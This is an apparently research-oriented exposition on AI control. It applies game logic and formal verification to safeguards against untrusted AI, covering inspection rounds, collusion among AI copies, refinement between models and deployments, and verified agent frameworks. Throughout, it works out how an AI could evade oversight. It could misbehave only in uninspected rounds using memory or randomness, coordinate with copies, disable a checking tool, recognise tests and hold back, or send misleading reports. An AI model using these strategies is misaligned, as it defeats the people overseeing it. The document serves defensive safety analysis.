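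where s is the people's strategy and t is the AI's. ATL has no way to state a condition on t. Strategy Logic, a richer language, can do so because its formulas refer to strategies directly. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* attaches an observation relation to each "there is" or "for every", while *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) expresses uniformity and lack of memory inside the formula.

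The problem is harder when people have full sight and the AI has partial sight and no memory. Raju and colleagues prove that deciding whether people have a winning strategy is then PSPACE-complete, even if the two sides take turns, and deciding whether the AI has one is NP-complete. As in the example of the guard and the two doors, it is possible that neither side has a winning strategy.

Once people have seen a deterministic AI without memory make a move in one situation, they know it will make the same move whenever things look the same to it. They can therefore test it where a harmful move does no damage and rely on the result later. Raju and colleagues use this to show that a fully sighted player who can win needs at most on the order of n² rounds in a game with n states, because each situation that is new to the opponent reveals one more of its moves. But people learn nothing about situations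 the AI has not yet met. In the proof of PSPACE-hardness, the fully sighted player has to find a course of play that never shows the opponent anything new after an initial phase.

The problem is harder still if the AI sees only part of the game's state but remembers everything it has seen. Chatterjee and Doyen study a game in which one player commits to a strategy, an opponent who sees only part of the state replies with its own, and an ally of the first player who sees the full state then chooses a strategy to fit both. The opponent could stand for the AI, the first player for a safeguard's written rules, and the ally for an engineer who responds to incidents. If the rules use less information than the AI has, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time. The algorithm again builds a larger game whose states are lists of possible states, this time using the AI's lists. If the rules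 can use more information than the AI has, a winning strategy may need so much memory that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it.

An analyst can also cap the AI's memory at m bits, which gives it 2^m possible memory states. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) describes the usual method, which is to include the contents of the player's memory in each game position and then treat the player as memoryless. Each extra bit doubles the number of positions. With 20 bits, the five-state access game grows to more than 5 million states.

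Raju and colleagues show that this construction correctly determines whether the AI can force a result. It does not establish what people can force, because in the enlarged game they can see the AI's memory, which may be hidden from them in reality. The table compares how hard it is to decide whether people with perfect information can enforce a goal such as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe.

| Limit on the AI | Effect on the model | Complexity |
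|---|---|---|
| None (standard ATL) | none | polynomial |
| Local state erased | fewer states | polynomial |
| Uniform strategies without memory | none | PSPACE-complete |
| Memory cap of m bits | up to 2^m times as many states, if the model includes the memory | PSPACE-hard; EXPTIME-hard if a short numeral can stand for a huge number of memory states |

Some cases of an EXPTIME-hard problem need exponential time, so a memory cap is practical only for an AI that can store very little. A page of 3,000 characters holds about 24,000 bits, and no model checker can handle 2^24,000 memory states one by one. For an AI that can keep notes, the analyst may as well assume unlimited memory.

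A small cap on memory can still rule out some strategies. In one of the games by Raju and colleagues, an opponent secretly picks a prime from a list, counts out a number N in public and then reveals the prime. The player has to give the remainder when N is divided by that prime. Any prime on the list might come up, so the player has to keep track of the remainders for all of them. For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 210 combinations of remainders, so the smallest memory that works is 8 bits. Games of this kind with n states can require on the order of √n bits.

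### Two rounds that look alike

In a two-round game, much depends on whether the AI has the one bit of information that identifies the round. People inspect the AI's work in round 1 but not in round 2, and the AI cannot tell the rounds apart. If it misbehaves in round 1, people catch it and the game ends.

| State | AI behaves | AI misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, inspected | round 2 | caught |
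| Round 2, not inspected | done | harm |

The AI wins if it behaves in round 1 and misbehaves in round 2. This safeguard fails under ATL because there is a run from round 1 through round 2 to *harm*.

One bit of memory is enough for the AI to win every time. The bit starts at 0, so the AI first behaves and sets it to 1. Once the bit is 1, the AI misbehaves.

A stateless deterministic AI never wins. It has to do the same thing in both rounds, so it either behaves twice and reaches *done* or misbehaves in the first round and reaches *caught*. The safeguard that ATL rejects is completely safe against this AI.

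A stateless AI can do better by choosing at random. If it misbehaves with probability p in each round, it wins with probability

(1 − p) × p,

since it has to behave once and then misbehave. The highest value is 1/4, at p = 1/2. If there are n rounds and people inspect all except the last, the chance is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, which is highest at p = 1/n. For ten rounds this gives about 3.9 per cent, and for 100 rounds about 0.37 per cent.

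Memory raises these figures quickly. In the ten-round game, an AI with one bit can keep track of whether the round number is odd or even. If it always behaves in odd rounds and misbehaves with probability 1/5 in even ones, its chance of winning is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8.2 per cent. With four bits it can count to ten and win every time.

The assumption of statelessness therefore has to cover the AI's whole environment as well as the AI itself. An AI that can write something in round 1 and read it in round 2 has memory. Even without memory, it can act differently in the two rounds if it can see any difference between them, such as the date.

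People who rely on statelessness may also choose a safeguard that fails badly without it. Suppose they can inspect only one of the two rounds, and they pick it at random. The AI knows the odds but not which round they picked, and it causes harm if it misbehaves in the uninspected round. The table shows the AI's best chance of causing harm.

| Chance that people inspect round 1 | Stateless, deterministic | Stateless, random | One bit of memory |
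|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Always inspecting round 1 is the best policy against a stateless AI and the worst against an AI with one bit of memory. An organisation that isn't sure whether the AI is stateless can inspect each round with probability 1/2, which limits the chance of harm to 1/2 in every column.

### The absent-minded driver

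Game theorists call this problem the absent-minded driver. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a version in which a man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

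If he has to choose a fixed action, he can never get home, and his best plan is to drive on to the motel. If he exits with probability q at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + (1 − q)².

The best value of q is 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The two-round game has the same structure, except that misbehaving replaces exiting and the payoff for the motel is 0.

The motel makes the driver more cautious, and an AI that valued an uneventful finish would be more cautious too. A stateless AI that values *harm* at 1, *caught* at 0 and *done* at 1/2 or more does best by never misbehaving. A worst-case analysis cannot rely on this caution, because the AI's values are unknown.

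It also matters when the random choice is made. Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish a single draw at the start, which selects a complete plan, from a fresh draw at every intersection. A driver who draws once will either always exit or always drive on, so he never gets home. They prove Isbell's 1957 result that fresh draws can beat every fixed plan only if the player may pass through the same situation twice without noticing. A stateless AI's 1/4 chance of winning also depends on fresh draws. If people control the source of randomness and supply the same random numbers and input in both rounds, the AI acts the same way twice and never wins.

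The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan although he has learned nothing new. Suppose he has planned not to exit and then comes to an intersection. He thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth 2, which is more than the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but that there is no inconsistency. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their answer to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein explain that they wanted to point out problems with the usual model of such decisions. The dispute doesn't affect the bound for the safeguard, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 however the AI chooses p.

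### Several AIs as one opponent

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another reading of such problems, also from Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different times and follow one common instruction. On this reading, two copies of an AI model that each handle one round, without knowing which, are in the same position as one stateless AI that handles both. The same analysis can therefore apply to limits on one AI's memory and limits on communication between AIs.

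When there are several AIs, the analyst has to decide which joint strategies to allow. If the AIs pool their observations fully, each can act on everything that any of them has seen, as if they were one player. If they only share a plan agreed beforehand, each acts on its own observations, but follows a strategy chosen jointly with the others. If they do not coordinate, each chooses its strategy independently. Standard ATL is more cautious than full pooling because it lets the opponents act on facts that none of them has seen.

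Game theory can measure the difference. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies teams that share a goal and play against one adversary. The team-maxmin value is the best result the team can guarantee when its members randomise independently. *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, a later paper on algorithms, suggests an application to security, where the team consists of resources that cannot communicate. In AI control, the AIs are the team and the people are the adversary.

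Suppose two AIs can each take route 1 or route 2, and a reviewer can watch one route. Harm occurs only if both AIs take the same route and the reviewer is watching the other. The reviewer knows the AIs' plan but not the results of their coin flips. The table shows the chance of harm that the AIs can guarantee.

| What the AIs can do | Neither sees which route the reviewer watches | One of them sees it |
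|---|---|---|
| Flip separate coins | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Use a shared coin, without messages | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exchange private messages during play | 1/2 | 1 |

When neither AI sees which route the reviewer watches, their chances with separate coins and with shared coins are the same as in the team game by Brice and colleagues. If one AI sees which route is free but cannot tell the other, the other still has to guess. If it can send a message, they succeed every time.

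A ban on messages therefore removes only the last row. A shared coin needs no messages, but it must exist before play begins or come from something both AIs can see. Copies of one model may not even need to agree on a plan, since each could work out the same plan from the same training and instructions. But being identical is a handicap if harm requires the copies to act differently in situations that look the same, as in the two-round game.

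According to *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, the team does worst if its members can never communicate, better if they can agree on a plan before play, and best if they can also communicate privately during play. The team's strategy also gets easier to compute as communication increases. The notes rate the problem as "very hard" without any communication, "sometimes hard" with prior agreement, and polynomial with private messages.

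Decentralised planning has the same difficulty. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for a limited number of rounds is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even for two agents with separate observations, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. For games without a limit on rounds, Chatterjee and Doyen point out that the problem is undecidable in general if two opponents each see something that the other does not. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) lists restrictions on a coalition that make the corresponding ATL problem decidable, including a lack of memory, hierarchical observation, pooling knowledge and sharing information by broadcast.

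These results mean that no efficient method finds the best joint plan in every game. A harmful joint plan may still be easy to find in a particular game, so people cannot rely on these results for protection from colluding AIs.

An analyst can avoid the hard problems by starting with standard ATL and treating all the AIs as one player. If people can enforce safety against that player, the safety case needs no assumption about collusion. If they can't, the model checker's saved replies show an attack, and the analyst can check whether it depends on one AI knowing what only another has seen. If it does, the safeguard may still hold, but the safety case needs evidence that the AIs cannot share that information.

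### The same limits in an evaluation

A control evaluation can impose these limits directly by restarting the red team's policy before each round, giving it only what the deployed AI would see, and running separate copies without a shared place to write. This avoids having to solve a PSPACE-complete problem, but the evaluators have to make sure that the limits hold both in the test and in deployment.

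The test may greatly understate the risk if the deployed AI can keep notes and the tested policy cannot. In the ten-round game, the best stateless policy causes harm in about 3.9 per cent of runs, while a deployed AI that can count causes it in every run. In the two-round game, a red team that tries only deterministic stateless policies will never cause harm, although a random stateless policy can cause it in a quarter of runs.

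Collusion needs a separate test because runs with only one copy of the red team's policy provide little evidence about attacks that need two. If the red team writes the policies for all the copies, it can build in a common plan. Allowing a common plan is appropriate when the deployed AIs are copies of one model, but it may be too cautious when they come from unrelated developers.

Evaluators can use the game model to check their set-up. Suppose they run the two-round game 200 times against a policy that should be stateless. The model predicts at most 50 cases of harm on average. If they observe 70, which is more than three standard deviations above 50, the policy has probably found some way to tell the rounds apart. A result below 50 does not confirm that the limits on the policy's information hold, because the policy may not have used the information available to it.

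Isolation between AIs can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages. An evaluation that assumes agents don't share their observations should therefore include its own test of their isolation. Without such evidence, a safety case should assume that the agents share everything they observe.

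## When a result about a game model holds for a real deployment

A model checker analyzes a table of states and moves. If it finds that the people can win, that result carries over to a real deployment as long as the model gives the AI at least the options it really has and gives the people at most the options they really have. A strategy that beats an AI with extra moves also beats one without them, and people who have more moves than the model gives them can still use that strategy.

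To show that a deployment is unsafe, an analyst needs a model that gives the AI at most its real options and the people at least theirs. A cautious model may contain an attack that the real AI could never carry out. Showing that a deployment is safe requires the reverse, so a single model can support both verdicts only if it gives the AI and the people exactly their real options.

### Matching moves between two games

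The real AI's actions rarely correspond one to one to the moves in a table, so "at least" and "at most" need a definition. In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, gave one that compares two games by means of a contest. Here the two games are the model and a more detailed description of the deployment. A challenger tries to expose a mismatch between them, and a matcher tries to keep them in step. Starting from the initial state of each game, they repeat four steps:

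1. The challenger picks a move for the people in the model.
2. The matcher picks a move for the people in the deployment.
3. The challenger picks the AI's reply in the deployment.
4. The matcher picks the AI's reply in the model, and the two games must now be in states with the same labels.

If the matcher can keep repeating these steps forever, the deployment refines the model. Steps 1 and 2 test whether people in the deployment can do what the model lets them do, and steps 3 and 4 test whether the model includes everything the AI can do in the deployment.

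Alur and colleagues prove that the matcher can keep going exactly when every formula true in the model is also true in the deployment, counting only formulas that use ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ for the people alone and never put "not" in front of it. These include ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe and the access game's combined goal of safety and use, but not "the AI has no winning strategy".

The useful half of the proof shows that a winning strategy for the model also keeps the real game safe. People play the real game while imagining a parallel run of the model. They use the winning strategy to choose a move in the model, then use step 2 to translate it into a real move. When the AI replies, they use step 4 to find a matching reply in the model. The imagined run is safe because the strategy wins in the model, and the real run is safe because it has the same labels.

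Suppose the real AI in the reviewer example can disable the checking tool, but the model omits that action and contains only the first two AI moves in this table.

| Reviewer's move | AI submits sound work | AI submits harmful work | AI disables the check and submits harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unchecked | done | harm | harm |
| Check, then release if sound | done | caught | harm |
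| Refuse to use the work | waiting | waiting | waiting |

In the model, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩F (done ∨ caught) is true, because the reviewer can check. In the deployment it is false, because the only row without *harm* is refusal, which never moves the game out of *waiting*. One round of the contest shows the mismatch. The challenger picks "check" in the model. If the matcher picks "check" or "release" in the deployment, the challenger disables the tool and the real game reaches *harm*. If the matcher picks "refuse", the real game stays in *waiting*. Neither outcome is possible in the model after a check.

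The plain safety formula, ⟨⟨reviewer⟩⟩G ¬harm, is true in both games, but in the deployment it is true only because the reviewer can refuse forever. The strategy "always check" wins in the model but fails in the deployment. An organisation that intends to use a particular strategy therefore has to confirm that it also works in the deployment, since the formula may be true there even if the strategy fails.

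Swapping the roles gives the model all three AI moves and the real AI only two. The matcher then wins by copying every move, and the model checker reports that the reviewer cannot enforce F (done ∨ caught), which is a false alarm.

One move in the model can represent many real actions. For example, a million ways of writing sound work can all correspond to the move "AI submits sound work" if they lead to states with the same labels. A small model can therefore represent a very large system.

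A game model and a deployment can have the same possible runs but differ in what a player can guarantee, so comparing runs is not enough to show that a result carries over. In an example by Alur and colleagues, two processes, *a* and *b*, work with two variables, *x* and *y*, which start as false and stay true once they become true. In one system, *a* controls *x* and *b* controls *y*. In the other, *b* controls both while both are false. The two systems have exactly the same possible runs, but *a* can make sure that *x* becomes true only in the first. If *a* stands for the people, *b* for the AI and *x* for "access is off", the two systems could produce identical logs even though people can make sure that access is turned off only in the first.

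Alur and colleagues show that the relation can hold for each of two players separately and still fail for the two as a team. If a safeguard needs a reviewer and a supervisor to act jointly, the analyst has to check the relation for the pair.

The deletion loop decides who wins the contest in polynomial time. It runs on pairs of states, one from each game, that have the same labels, and deletes every pair from which the matcher cannot survive a round. For formulas with a single ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ at the front, the contest is slightly stricter than necessary. The exact condition for those formulas is a weaker relation, alternating trace containment, but deciding it is EXPTIME-complete.

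Both methods compare two formal descriptions. They can link a small model to a more detailed one, and similar methods can continue down to program code, but showing that the most detailed description matches actual machines and people requires evidence from observation. Testers of ordinary software have studied a similar problem. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) compares alternating refinement with the relations testers use to judge whether a system conforms to its model.

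### Where models depart from the real system

Disabling the check is an unmodelled channel, meaning the AI can use it to affect the outcome but the table doesn't include it. The messages METR reported between supposedly isolated agents are another example.

Timing errors can have the same effect without any new action. In version 2 of the access game, people can stop the AI after it prepares an attack and before it strikes. Suppose the real AI can act twice in the time people need for one decision. It can then prepare and strike while people wait in *access*, so the "wait" row now contains *harm*. As in version 1, people can then have safety or use but not both.

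Merging actions too coarsely is harder to notice. "AI submits harmful work" might cover both crude sabotage, which a check catches, and subtle sabotage, which it misses. A table that gives only *caught* for this move is wrong about the subtle cases. Under the transfer rule, actions with different results can be merged safely if the model includes all the results and lets the AI choose between them. A merged state should keep every AI move that exists in any of the original states, but a human move only if it is available and has the modelled effect in all of them.

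A model also breaks the rule if it gives people more ability than they have in the real deployment, for instance by letting them see *prepared* when their screens show nothing unusual.

The contest cannot reveal a bad definition of harm, because it compares only labels. If neither description labels a leak of private data as *harm*, the two still match perfectly, but the proof does not cover leaks. The defenders' goal in the server network had a related fault, because it allowed an attacker to take the data and leave.

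Some errors come from the logic's semantics, its rules for deciding when a formula is true. ATL normally assumes a global clock, with all players choosing an action at every tick. AI agents, servers and reviewers mostly work at their own speeds, so an asynchronous model may describe them better. In such a model, players act separately and synchronise only on shared events. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020) report in *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* that their earlier framework for these models could count losing strategies as winning, and vice versa.

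One reason is that the earlier framework ignored runs that stop. In one example, two conference organisers must choose the same option, on site or online, before either event can happen. If each insists on a different option, they deadlock, and a semantics that counts only infinite runs excludes that run. A strategy that always ends in deadlock therefore leaves no runs to check, so it satisfies "the job eventually gets finished" because no run contradicts it. A safeguard that requires two people to approve the same decision could pass the check this way.

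Jamroga and colleagues repair the framework by adding "silent" transitions, which let a run continue when no real event can happen. They prove that an established technique for shrinking asynchronous models still works after this change. The earlier framework also misrepresented situations in which one agent decides what happens next and another only reacts. That distinction matters when an AI makes requests and people respond to them.

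### Bugs in software that had been proved correct

Ordinary software provides evidence about where such gaps turn up. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each came with a proof that a computer had checked. The researchers read the code, tested the running systems and found 16 bugs:

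| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and the operating system or network | 11 | a crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Verification tools | 3 | an incorrect program can pass verification |
| Specification | 2 | a test condition is always true |

A search lasting more than eight months found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent. This is a success for the proofs, because even mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

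Most of the bugs in the connecting layer violate the transfer rule. Five involved communication, three disk operations, and three limits on resources such as memory. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the real network could lose a message or deliver it twice. The environment therefore had moves that the proof did not cover, and a duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely stored the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost information. In another Verdi bug, code generated from the verified program ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover stack limits.

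The specification bugs resemble a badly defined harm label. The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it stopped filtering out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification did not require filtering but disagreed that this was a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. Users who expected each request to take effect only once would still have been wrong to rely on the proof for that.

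The three systems were research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from 16 bugs, and they cannot say how many they missed. Still, testing tools aimed mainly at the interface components could detect 13 of the 16 bugs, and those components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. Accidents such as a crash or a lost message were enough to trigger these failures. An untrusted AI might create the same conditions on purpose, so the rarity of such accidents in normal operation would give little reassurance.

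### How far formal guarantees can reach

Critics of formal verification in AI safety doubt that it can provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has a complete set of rules for a human body or a society. Even with perfect rules, a prediction would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can collect. A customer who receives a proof about a machine also has to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the guarantee covered errors in the software, not the success of the landing. The critics expect AI to help write proofs long before it can supply the missing models and measurements.

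Many supporters of formal methods accept much of this. They say a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification but not the gap between the specification and the world, so they treat proofs as one layer of defence among several. Some more ambitious supporters hope to close the second gap too. Others object that the critics choose needlessly hard targets. Proving that a DNA sequence can never hurt anyone would require a model of the human body, but proving that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials would not.

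The main question is whether a narrow property that people can describe formally is enough to prevent the harm. In the reviewer example, the property "no work leaves the system without a check" depends mostly on software permissions, and a proof could come close to establishing it. Whether a check catches harmful work depends on human judgement, and the critics have the stronger case there. The first property is still worth proving because it leaves an attacker fewer routes, but the claim that no harm will occur needs both properties.

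### When an assumption holds only most of the time

An analyst may know that an assumption will sometimes fail and want to know how much of the goal survives. The ordinary ATL* formula for "if the assumption always holds, the goal always holds" is no help, because a single failure of the assumption makes it true whatever happens to the goal. Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace true and false with five values. For the statement that *p* always holds, they are:

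| Value | How often *p* holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | in every round |
| 0111 | in all but finitely many rounds |
| 0011 | in infinitely many rounds, but it also fails in infinitely many |
| 0001 | in at least one round, but only finitely many |
| 0000 | never |

The value of a formula that starts with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ is the highest value that group A can guarantee. The formula "if the assumption, then the goal" has the value 1 when the goal's value is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise it has the goal's value. If the assumption falls slightly short of 1, the formula therefore keeps the value 1 only if the goal falls short by no more than the same amount.

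Murano and colleagues illustrate this with an electricity grid in which utility companies promise a stable supply if every consumer stays within an agreed limit. Under the ordinary formula, the companies have no obligation if one consumer exceeds the limit even once. If the robust formula has the value 1111, the companies have a strategy that ensures the grid is unstable only finitely often when consumers break the limit only finitely often.

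The same logic gives a worse result when applied to the reviewer. Suppose the assumption is that the checking tool works, the goal is ¬harm, and the reviewer always checks. The AI disables the tool in one round and gets harmful work through. The assumption has the value 0111 because it failed once. The goal has the value 0001 because *harm* is a final state, so ¬harm held only in the rounds before the attack. The ordinary formula is true of this run, but the robust one has the value 0001, which shows that safety depended entirely on the tool.

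When harm is permanent, the values 0111 and 0011 cannot occur for this goal, so the logic cannot describe a partial success. It is better suited to failures a system can recover from, such as an interruption in monitoring. Even there, "finitely many" rounds could be a million. The analyst must also write the assumption down before the logic can weaken it, so this approach does not help with channels nobody has thought of.

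Checking the basic robust logic is PTIME-complete, as it is for ATL. Formulas like the one for the grid, which put an if-then between two "always" statements inside ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩, belong to a richer version that is as hard to check as ATL*. Murano and colleagues leave an implementation to future work.

### How closely an evaluation resembles deployment

The conditions under which a control evaluation's result holds in deployment also depend on whether the attacks succeeded. A successful attack reveals a danger in deployment if the deployed AI could do what the red team did and the tested safeguard was no weaker than the deployed one. Failed attacks are evidence of safety only if the red team had at least the AI's options and skill and the tested safeguard was no stronger than the deployed one. Giving the red team extra information about the safeguard is therefore cautious, just as giving the AI extra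 moves in a model is.

Staged tasks can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If evaluators make 100 of 200 submissions harmful to get enough data, the reviewers will soon expect trouble and may check more carefully than colleagues who have seen thousands of sound submissions in a row. A realistic rate of attack would make the test far more expensive. If only one submission in 1,000 were harmful, the evaluators would need about 100,000 submissions to observe 100 harmful ones.

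The test environment usually contains imitations of real systems, so the test will miss any attack that depends on something the imitations lack. Connecting the test to real systems would remove some of these gaps but could cause real damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organisations.

The red team's policy stands in for the deployed AI, but its work may differ from the AI's in style, length or speed. A monitor might react to those differences instead of to the harm, and would then catch the red team more often than it would catch the AI. Evaluators can check for this by having the red team's policy also submit sound work and counting the false alarms.

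An AI that can recognise a test is mainly a problem for evaluations of its own behaviour. It can tell whether it is being checked, which is the one bit of information that decided the two-round game where people inspected only the first round. Suppose a hostile AI guesses correctly 90 per cent of the time whether it is in a test, and misbehaves whenever it guesses that it is not. It will misbehave in 10 per cent of test runs and 90 per cent of real ones, so the test understates the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of nine.

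A control evaluation mostly avoids this problem, because the red team's policy attacks during the test. But if that policy is itself a language model, it may recognise the test and hold back, and the evaluators could mistake its lack of effort for a strong safeguard. The usefulness measurement is also vulnerable, because evaluators normally take it while the untrusted AI does its ordinary work. A hostile AI can work well during the evaluation and badly afterwards, so the measurement predicts later usefulness only while the AI cooperates.

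## Proving agent software safe for every action the AI can take

People write game models by hand, and a model may not match the software it describes. Moon and Varshney reduce this risk with containment verification, which proves a property of the software an AI acts through. An AI agent usually runs inside an agent framework, a program that receives the AI's requests and then reads a file, calls a tool or refuses. The framework is ordinary code, so engineers can prove things about it.

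### An AI that may return anything

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer states what each part of a program must achieve, and the verifier tries to prove that the code achieves it for all possible inputs.

The Dafny program represents the AI as a procedure without a body. It declares the procedure's name and return type, Action, but has no code for choosing which value to return. The verifier therefore has to allow for any Action at every call. Computer scientists call this treatment "havoc".

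Suppose one kind of action is "read the file at this path". The path can be any text, so there are infinitely many such actions, and the framework has to handle all of them correctly. The AI can also make its requests in any order. A proof for all sequences of requests covers every strategy the AI might follow, as a positive ATL verdict does. Moon and Varshney add that the proof holds whether the AI is aligned, misaligned or superintelligent.

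### Two machines and three conditions

A boundary event is an effect the framework has on the outside world, such as reading a file. The policy is a formula Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true if the framework may respond to action a in state s with event e and move to state s′. When the framework refuses a request, it produces an event with no effect.

The proof compares two state machines that receive the same actions. The abstract machine contains only the rules, for example that the agent may read files in one folder. The concrete machine follows the framework's control loop in more detail, including its refusals and early exits. A relation R pairs states of the two machines, and a relation Q pairs their events. Moon and Varshney require three conditions:

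1. **Matching start.** R pairs the two initial states.
2. **Matching steps.** Whenever the machines are in paired states and the concrete machine takes a step on some action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action that produces a paired event and ends in a paired state.
3. **Preserved safety.** If the abstract step in such a match obeys the abstract machine's policy, the concrete step obeys the concrete machine's policy.

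Suppose the AI requests a file outside the permitted folder. A correct loop refuses, and the abstract machine can match this by refusing too. If a bug lets the loop read the file, the abstract machine has no matching step, because its rules don't allow that read. Condition 2 then fails, and Dafny rejects the proof.

The soundness theorem also assumes that the abstract machine obeys its policy for every sequence of actions. If all the premises hold, the concrete machine does too. The proof shows that every run of the concrete machine has a matching abstract run with exactly the same AI actions. The machines start in paired states by condition 1. By condition 2, the abstract machine can match each concrete step and end in a paired state, so it can match the whole run. Every step of the abstract run obeys the policy, so by condition 3 every step of the concrete run does too.

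### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph in which each node does one job and emits an action that determines which node runs next. The AI can choose from four kinds of action, and the proof establishes three properties for every run:

- The agent reads only files whose path lies under a chosen folder.
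- The agent calls only tools on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set limit.

The proof is written in six Dafny modules. The three properties alone are not enough for the induction, so the proof also includes supporting facts, such as the fact that the length of the recorded history equals the step count. Dafny compiles the verified program to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden requests, the Python version recorded only permitted events.

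The researchers tried two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. The researchers have not yet tried larger frameworks such as LangChain, where each new kind of action would add cases to the proof.

The properties are narrower than they may sound. The tool property checks which tool the AI calls but not what it does with the tool. If the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the AI can do almost anything without breaking the policy. The file property requires the path to begin with the folder's name. If the check only compares text, the operating system may still open a file outside that folder.

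### What the guarantee still assumes

Moon and Varshney name three ways a deployment could still become unsafe: the proof that links the two machines fails, an external effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy omits something people care about. Dafny can detect only a failed proof.

The theorem therefore depends on effect exclusivity, the assumption that no effect bypasses the interface. People also have to trust the policy, the relations R and Q, Dafny's verifier and compiler, the Python runtime, the operating system, the hardware, and the code that turns the AI's text into a value of type Action. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, most of the bugs in verified systems were in connecting code of this kind. The concrete machine does not describe timing or concurrent processes, so the proof does not cover them.

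*PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agents' long-term memory, states the same limit for its proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Moon and Varshney argue that their assumptions, unlike those about an AI's motives, do not weaken as AI becomes more capable, because they concern fixed code. The code does stay the same, but a more capable AI is more likely to find any flaw already in it. The theorem makes the AI's skill irrelevant only for actions that go through the interface.

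### Deceptive messages and combined actions

A policy can check who receives a message but not whether the message is true. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the method's scope because they depend on what the AI's words mean. If a policy permits the agent to send reports to its supervisor, a report designed to mislead the supervisor also complies.

Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm. An agent might read a confidential file in its folder and then use an approved tool to send a message containing the file's contents. PocketFlow's policy permits both actions, so the proof does not rule out the leak.

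The theorem would allow a stricter policy, because Π can refer to the state and the state can record what the agent has read. *Tether* (2026) describes such a policy, which tracks secret data. A Lean proof shows by induction that *Tether*'s seven safety properties hold after any finite sequence of permitted actions. But somebody has to anticipate a harmful combination of actions before a policy can forbid it. If several agents each contribute one harmless-looking step, the policy also needs a shared record of their actions.

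### A fixed safeguard instead of a human player

Containment verification has an AI player but no human player. In ATL, the result would be

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G *obeyed*,

where ∅ is the empty group and *obeyed* means that the latest step complied with the policy. An empty group has no choices to make, so the formula is true only if the policy holds in every possible run. The framework's code is one fixed strategy, and the proof shows that this strategy wins.

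A failed proof may mean that the framework is unsafe, or only that the proof lacks a supporting fact. Either way, it doesn't show whether people could build a safe framework with the same features. A model checker can determine this for its model by evaluating ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G safe.

The deletion loop finds the set of states in which people can stay safe. In a Dafny proof, the author must supply such a set, called an invariant, and the verifier checks that the program starts inside it and that no AI action leads out of it. This is more work for the author, but the proof can cover infinitely many states, such as all possible file paths, which no table could list.

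An engineer could add a reviewer as another procedure without a body, which may approve or reject anything. The proof would then cover a reviewer who approves everything, so it could show only that nothing happens without approval. *Agenra* (2026) describes a verified program for authorising agents' actions, and its guarantee has the same limit. The program checks that an approval exists and uses it up before a tool runs, but it does not check the reviewer's judgement.

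The theorem also does not require the framework to be useful, so one that refuses every request satisfies it. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a safe fallback. An AI drafts several steps of a plan, such as when to charge a battery. Starting from the first step, a trusted checker finds the longest sequence that breaks no constraint and does not cost too much, and the system carries it out. If no sequence passes, a slower trusted solver chooses the next step.

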